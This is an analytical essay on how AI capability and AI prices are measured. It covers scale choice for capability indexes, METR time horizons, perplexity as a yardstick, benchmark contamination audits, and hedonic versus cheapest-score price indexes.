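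Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could relabel them 1, 4 and 9, and adjust each benchmark's curve of expected score against capability so that every model keeps the same expected score. No benchmark result could then show which labels are right, but the two gaps between the models, which were equal, would now be 3 and 5. The only argument against the new labels is that the adjusted curves no longer have the standard shape. Mokken scaling, which doesn't assume a particular shape, determines only the order of the models.

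School testers face the same difficulty when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. According to the essay, the differences between pupils seem to shrink or grow sharply with age depending on the method used, and there is little evidence to show which result is right.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But by Ho and colleagues' method, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, yet many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, and that estimates for the early models were unreliable. Impressions are also imprecise, so the mismatch doesn't refute the scale, but it leaves the claim of equal steps dependent mainly on the choice of curve.

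### The case for the Rasch model

The best reply comes from the Rasch model, a stricter version of item response theory in which every task has the same slope. Under this model, if one test-taker has twice another's odds of success on one task, the same is true on every task, however hard, so the comparison doesn't depend on the mix of tasks.

The two-model example comes close to this. A's odds of success are 4 on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones, and B's are 9 and 0.67. B's odds are 2.25 times A's on easy tasks and 2.67 times A's on hard ones, while its success rates are 1.125 times A's on easy tasks and 2 times A's on hard ones. If B had solved 36% of the hard tasks instead of 40%, both odds ratios would be exactly 2.25.

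For a test that fits the model,

odds of success = strength of the model ÷ difficulty of the task

Here the analogy with prices works. The observed odds combine a quantity and something like a price, division separates them, and strength is on a ratio scale whose zero means never succeeding. (With equal slopes, one number can be proportional to a model's odds on both kinds of task, which was impossible with success rates.)

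Real benchmarks have different slopes. With Epoch AI's slopes, a 10-point rise in capability multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so how many times stronger the model becomes depends on the benchmark. Keeping only benchmarks with similar slopes would change the basket. It would also make any test of the equal-slope assumption circular, because the benchmarks would have been chosen to fit it.

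Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has 2.25 times the odds of one who gets 4 out of 10, but according to the essay, this doesn't make the first pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Games are a partial exception, since being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. Still, the best chess programs never lose to people, which would make their odds of winning infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

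This last objection is strong against claims about general ability but much weaker against narrow ones. A company that wants its invoices processed cares how likely a model is to process them correctly. If the test is a fair sample of those invoices, there is no further ability to measure.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that temperature once had a similar problem, because different kinds of thermometer agreed only at the points where their makers had calibrated them to agree. The Epoch index also has two fixed points, and a different curve through those points could give different values everywhere else. Physicists eventually found a theory of heat that justified one scale, and the essay allows that AI researchers might do the same for capability.

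The essay also concedes that people can often rank large gaps. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. By the same kind of judgement, capability is probably closer to the Epoch index than to its 250th power. Such judgements limit the choice of scale, but only very loosely.

### Hours of human work

METR measures a model's time horizon in hours of human work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times skilled people on each task, then fits an S-curve to each model's successes against the logarithm of those times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

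*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Hours can be divided, since ten hours are twice five, but treating them as units of capability causes problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would have added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI combined, which the essay regards as absurd. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, but the same problem arises with any steady exponential, because each doubling adds more than everything before it.

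On a logarithmic scale the update looks ordinary, at 1.3 doublings compared with the 8.2 between a horizon of one minute and that of Opus 4.5. The logarithm of the horizon also roughly tracks what METR counts directly, which is the share of its tasks that a model completes. The essay found that a rise of about 6 percentage points in that share corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. Steady growth in the number of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in hours.

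The essay attributes the exponential curve to people taking exponentially longer as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need an hour for an exam question that would take someone else weeks of study. If this explanation is right, capability itself could be rising in a straight line, as it does on the Epoch index. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. "Steady" and "exponential" progress may therefore be the same progress measured in different units.

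The unit also depends on whose work is timed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired, on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If faster people had set the times for every task, all the horizons would be shorter. That would be harmless if they all shrank by the same factor, as in converting dollars to euros, but different people set the times for different tasks, so the factor may differ between tasks.

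The ratio between two models' horizons also depends on the success rate used to measure them. At 50%, Opus 4.6's horizon was 145% longer than its predecessor's, but at 80% it was about 40% longer. METR (2026) cautions that its 20% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent of the 50% one, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Extra successes on long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon.

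A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, because the extra successes made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. This is a worse fault than uneven spacing, because a model that does at least as well on every task should never get a lower score. It probably matters little for large differences between models, but it could reverse a close ranking.

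*How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the earlier figures, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. The newer tasks should help with that, but they don't show how much more useful a model with a longer horizon is. The essay notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers gave results ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats.

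### How well a model predicts text

A measure that needs no tasks would avoid the problem of the changing basket. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

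The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on its own unpublished code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems when it reached about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can better monitor their models.

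Loss has a zero and a standard unit, as a ratio scale does, but even the best possible model would have a loss above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows what that minimum loss is. Measured from zero, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is 23%. If the lowest possible loss on this code were 0.50, the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.26, or by 47%.

The result also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of one quarter. If the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If the word is two tokens with a probability of one half each, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look better. Dividing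 the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. His figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's internal capability index:

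| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it, so the two measures give opposite answers about which model is better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

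Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much a model's loss leaves out about its capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the loss of 19 reasoning models on text newer than their training data, correcting for differences in tokenization. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. The result was much the same on code, web pages and other text, which is some evidence that the choice of text matters less than the choice of tasks.

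The measures also disagree about when progress sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On the Epoch index, GPT-5 was already 24 points above GPT-4, and the speed-up came in 2024. Loss is probably a good measure of the first stage of training, but as a deflated measure of what users get, it would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

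### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about AI progress stay true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, while others need more.

| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| B solves more tasks than A of both kinds | Order |
| Developer Y reached X's level six months later | Order and release dates |
| This year's gain was twice last year's | Steps of equal size |
| B is 43% more capable than A | Steps of equal size and a true zero |

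The Fisher result belongs in the last row only if someone reads it as a statement about capability. The scores alone are enough to show the narrower reading, that B solves 43% more of these tasks, averaged over the two mixes. They also show that B fails 28% less often, and a tester who reports both figures warns readers that neither is the size of the gain in capability.

Claims about a change of pace are harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that the pace of capability gains had doubled since October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

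Suppose an index rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next. The pace has doubled, and changing the index's starting point or rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would not alter that. But if true capability followed the logarithm of the amount by which the index exceeds 120, the two years' gains would be equal, because 10, 20 and 40 are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has shown that capability follows either that curve or the index itself. A doubling that appeared on several scales with different spacing would be more convincing than a precise estimate on one. Price indexes that use benchmark scores to hold quality constant have the same weakness, since a change in the benchmark's scale can change the price index even when the models' rankings stay the same.

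Time lags are safer. If an open-weight model matches a closed model that came out six months earlier, the lag is six months whether the tester counts successes, failures, odds or hours. But "matches" only has a clear meaning if the models are similar enough, which A and C are not. A lag also can't show how fast the leading model is improving, because there is no model ahead of it to measure from.

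## Price indexes for AI services that use benchmark scores

AI companies post what they charge for access to their models, usually per million tokens, so a statistician can look up the price of an AI service but not of a benchmark task. Quality is harder to determine. To work out how fast AI is getting cheaper, the statistician has to know which models are equally good, and benchmark scores are the main evidence. If the scores are inflated or the capability scale is badly spaced, the price index will be wrong, and researchers can measure by how much.

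### Following each model's own price

Suppose three models have these prices per million tokens:

| | Capability | Price in January | Price in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| Model L | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| Model M | 3 | not on sale | $4 |

A matched-model index compares only K and L, so it shows no change, although $4 now buys a better model. M joins the comparison only in its second month on sale, when its price is compared with its own first-month price, so the index never includes the better value M offered at launch.

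A hedonic index uses all five prices. It comes from a regression:

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The price gradient, β, is how much one more unit of capability adds to the log price. In this example it is 0.42. The month effects measure how prices change at constant capability.

Because every month has its own effect, the errors average zero within each month. The change in the index therefore splits exactly into two terms:

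change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

−0.09 = 0.12 − 0.42 × 0.5

The average price rose because M is one of the more expensive models, but average capability rose enough that prices at constant capability fell by about 9%.

### Zhu's index

Zhu built an index of this kind from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Most of the prices were recovered from archived web pages. Both prices and scores were available for 500 models. The prices cover text and code, and are calculated for a customer who sends three tokens for every token the model writes.

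The capability scale uses the same kind of formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten of the 64 benchmarks serve as anchors:

- knowledge and science: MMLU, ARC, GPQA Diamond
- common sense: HellaSwag, WinoGrande
- mathematics: GSM8K, MATH Level 5, a mock version of the AIME competition
- other: WeirdML, METR's time horizons

Each anchor benchmark has at least ten scores on either side of July 2024 and still separates newer models. The calculation fits the anchors first, then holds their slopes and difficulties fixed while it estimates everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few results from distorting the scale, but any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

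Between January 2025 and July 2026, the log of the price at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by about 40% a year. The matched-model index fell by 0.07, or 7%. The price term was +0.07 a year, so the average posted price rose. The capability term was −0.58 a year and accounts for the entire decline.

The index fell in steps as new models arrived. Half the decline came in two months, February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index, and September 2025, when two small versions of GPT-5 did. In the three months with the largest changes, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

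Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their marketplace data. Their hedonic index fell by 71% a year, while their matched-model index fell by 14%. When they weighted the matched models by tokens sold, that index rose by about 11% a year, because two heavily used models had low launch prices that later went up.

Their hedonic index also weights by tokens and holds speed and a few other features constant, which may explain part of its faster fall. Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight because usage data do not cover the whole period. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting by usage made the decline steeper.

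### Removing the suspect benchmarks

Zhu then tested the anchors for differential item functioning, treating each benchmark as a single question. The first preregistered test compares models released before a benchmark's publication with those released after it. This test could not be run on seven of the ten anchors because almost every model in the data was released after they were published. The second preregistered test compares models by year of release, after allowing for the ceiling on scores. It could be run on nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

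Refitting the scale without those six hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two scales was 0.998. (With 496 models, that is still compatible with moves of about nine places each, which would matter to someone choosing among the top five.)

The effect on the price index depends on how the calculation handles error in the capability estimates, which are much less precise for models with few scores. There were three treatments:

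- The plausible-values method, chosen in advance, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from its range of uncertainty and averages the results. The draws ignore prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability.
- Regression calibration pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month.
- The point-estimate method treats each estimate as exact.

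The table shows the annual fall in the log of the price, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

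Under regression calibration and the point estimate, removing the six benchmarks cuts the rate by more than half, but under plausible values the difference could easily be zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

In the three-model example, lowering model M from 3 to 2.1 on the capability scale would leave it the best model, but the measured price decline would shrink from 9% to 2%.

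In Zhu's data, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount on both scales, with point estimates of 1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations, but the price gradient differed. With all ten anchors, one additional standard deviation of capability was associated with a price 2.7 times as high. Without the six flagged anchors, the price was only 1.6 times as high, so the same rise in capability counted for about half as much.

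None of this proves that the six benchmarks were contaminated, since models from different years differ in many ways besides their training data. The list of suspect benchmarks also came from Zhu's own audit, so the slower index can't confirm that the audit was right.

The second scale has problems too. The six flagged benchmarks supply about 90% of the anchor scores for models released before July 2024 (707 of 783, by the counts in Zhu's appendix), so removing them leaves little to connect older models to newer ones. The four remaining anchors may not be clean either. Three of them, WeirdML, the mock AIME and METR's time horizons, were the only anchors on which the registered main test could be run, and it flagged all three. The comparison is good evidence that the rate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, but it doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

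Zhu lists several other limits. The index uses list prices, so it would miss any growth in discounts. The period is short, and starting it one month later lowers the main rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu also chose the end date after looking at the data. An earlier version ran to August 2026 and reported a rate of 0.73, but the August prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median change was zero, so most of the apparent fall that month came from the change of source. Dropping August was probably right, though it was not part of the registered plan.

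### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Most research on AI prices uses a simpler method, tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed benchmark score. In 2025 Epoch AI found that this price had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year.

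*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) applied the method to the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 13 a year from 2023 across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, using a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

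*The Price of Progress* fits a regression only to models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier one. It estimates that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a mock AIME, which the researchers summarise as 5 to 10. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in cost.

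The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published quality-adjusted indicators of AI prices based on models' characteristics, prices and providers. According to Zhu, the aggregate indicator fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year. The table shows the estimates on one scale.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Times cheaper per year |
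|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models' prices per token, at constant capability | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across treatments and anchors) |
| OECD | Prices of several kinds of AI, adjusted for quality | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 2.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Prices per token, weighted by use | Feb 2024 – Oct 2026 | 3.4 |
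| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a score | From 2023 | 13 |

### Why the rates differ

Looking only at the cheapest models is part of the explanation. When the regression in *The Price of Progress* covers every model, the factor for GPQA Diamond drops from 5.3 to 3.8. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and that price fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

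A price index also depends on whether it measures the price per token or per answer. If the price of a token halves and a newer model needs a fifth as many tokens per answer, the cost of an answer falls tenfold. The cost of an answer can also rise while token prices fall, because reasoning models write many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* gives this as one reason its rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 rates, which were per token. Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task, but its margins of error were too wide to show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study.

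How fast prices fall may depend most on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reaches that score, and by a factor of 4.7 two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. In *The Price of Progress*, the factor was 31 for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 for the lowest. An average therefore depends on how many recently reached scores a study includes. Costs can also fall unevenly over time on a single benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

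Contamination could make the fastest estimated rates of price decline too high. Suppose the cheapest model that would score 75% without training on similar questions costs 10 cents a question. A 2-cent model that would otherwise score 70% gets 76% because it did train on them. The recorded price of a 75% score is then 2 cents, one-fifth of what it should be. As the number of models grows, the cheapest one above the threshold is more likely to have got there through such training or luck. If this problem has grown over time, it exaggerates the price decline. Zhu's audit flagged six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, the main benchmark in Roodman's report.

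A hedonic index is less sensitive to one inflated score because it averages over many models and benchmarks. But that average includes overpriced old models, so it is of little use to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate one. The two methods suit different purposes, and a factor of 13 would be a poor deflator for total customer spending on AI.

### Deflating scores by what they cost

The cost of reaching a fixed score has been falling, but *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from testers paying for larger models and longer reasoning. To check this, the researchers estimated the yearly rise in the log-odds of a score with and without holding the cost of the run fixed.

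| Benchmark | Yearly rise in log-odds | At constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Mock AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 |

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year overall, but by 0.68 with spending held constant. For a score that starts at 50%, the first rate leads to 79% after a year and the second to 66%. Spending made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of an answer.

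The figure of one half comes from the best-value models. Across all the models in the data, controlling for cost reduced the yearly rise from 0.96 to 0.59, or by about 40%. It made no difference among the seven models that each set a new record on GPQA Diamond, though seven are too few to be conclusive. The link between spending and scores also may not be causal. A more expensive model may be better for reasons unrelated to the price of running it, and some of that advantage would be attributed to spending in a regression.

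Spending is still a good candidate for a deflator, because it has a unit and a true zero, and testers can record it. The correction would look like the one for difficulty:

gain at constant cost = change in log-odds − b × change in log cost

Here b is the effect of spending on the score. If a tenfold increase in spending adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and the best score rises from 50% at $1 a question to 80% at $10, the nominal gain is 1.39 in log-odds. Subtracting the 0.6 due to spending leaves a gain of 0.79 at constant cost, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 69%.

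A tester with access to the models can avoid the regression by setting a budget and reporting the best score within it. *The Price of Progress* does this with past results. Under a fixed budget, scores on GPQA Diamond levelled off, while scores on the other two benchmarks rose at similar rates whatever the budget. This method would also help with effort settings, since a budget in dollars is easier to compare across developers than a setting called "high".

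A fixed dollar budget buys more computation every year as chips improve and competition lowers prices. This matters to customers, but a researcher interested in better algorithms would need to hold computation constant instead of the budget. *The Price of Progress* attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, after removing the estimated effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

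Unlike contamination, higher spending doesn't make a score false, because a model that solves a problem with an hour of expensive reasoning has still solved it. Deflating a score by cost changes its meaning from what AI can do to what it can do for a given amount of money, so testers should publish the deflated score alongside the original.

### Prices as a unit of capability

Capability has no natural unit, which is one of the main problems with deflating scores, but a hedonic index doesn't need one. If every capability number doubled, the price gradient would halve and their product would stay the same. Moving the zero makes no difference either, because the index uses only changes in capability. The only remaining source of error is the relative spacing of the models.

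A tester could use this exchange rate to express a capability gain as the extra price it would command. In Zhu's main estimate, the capability term of 0.58 a year adds up to 0.87 over 18 months. By that measure, the capability of the average model on sale in July 2026 would have cost about 2.4 times as much as that of the average model in January 2025. This is a real gain in an understandable unit, which comes from the market rather than an editor's choice of scale.

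The estimate isn't precise enough to rely on yet. It ranges from just under 2 to just over 4 across the three treatments and two sets of anchors. It is also unclear whether the market price of capability is rising or falling. By the point estimates, the gradient halved between the first and last windows of the data with all ten anchors, but nearly doubled without the six flagged ones.

Prices reflect costs, competition and subsidies as well as capability. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. If those subsidies shrank and developers raised the prices of their strongest models the most, the price gradient would rise, and the same gain in capability would look larger.
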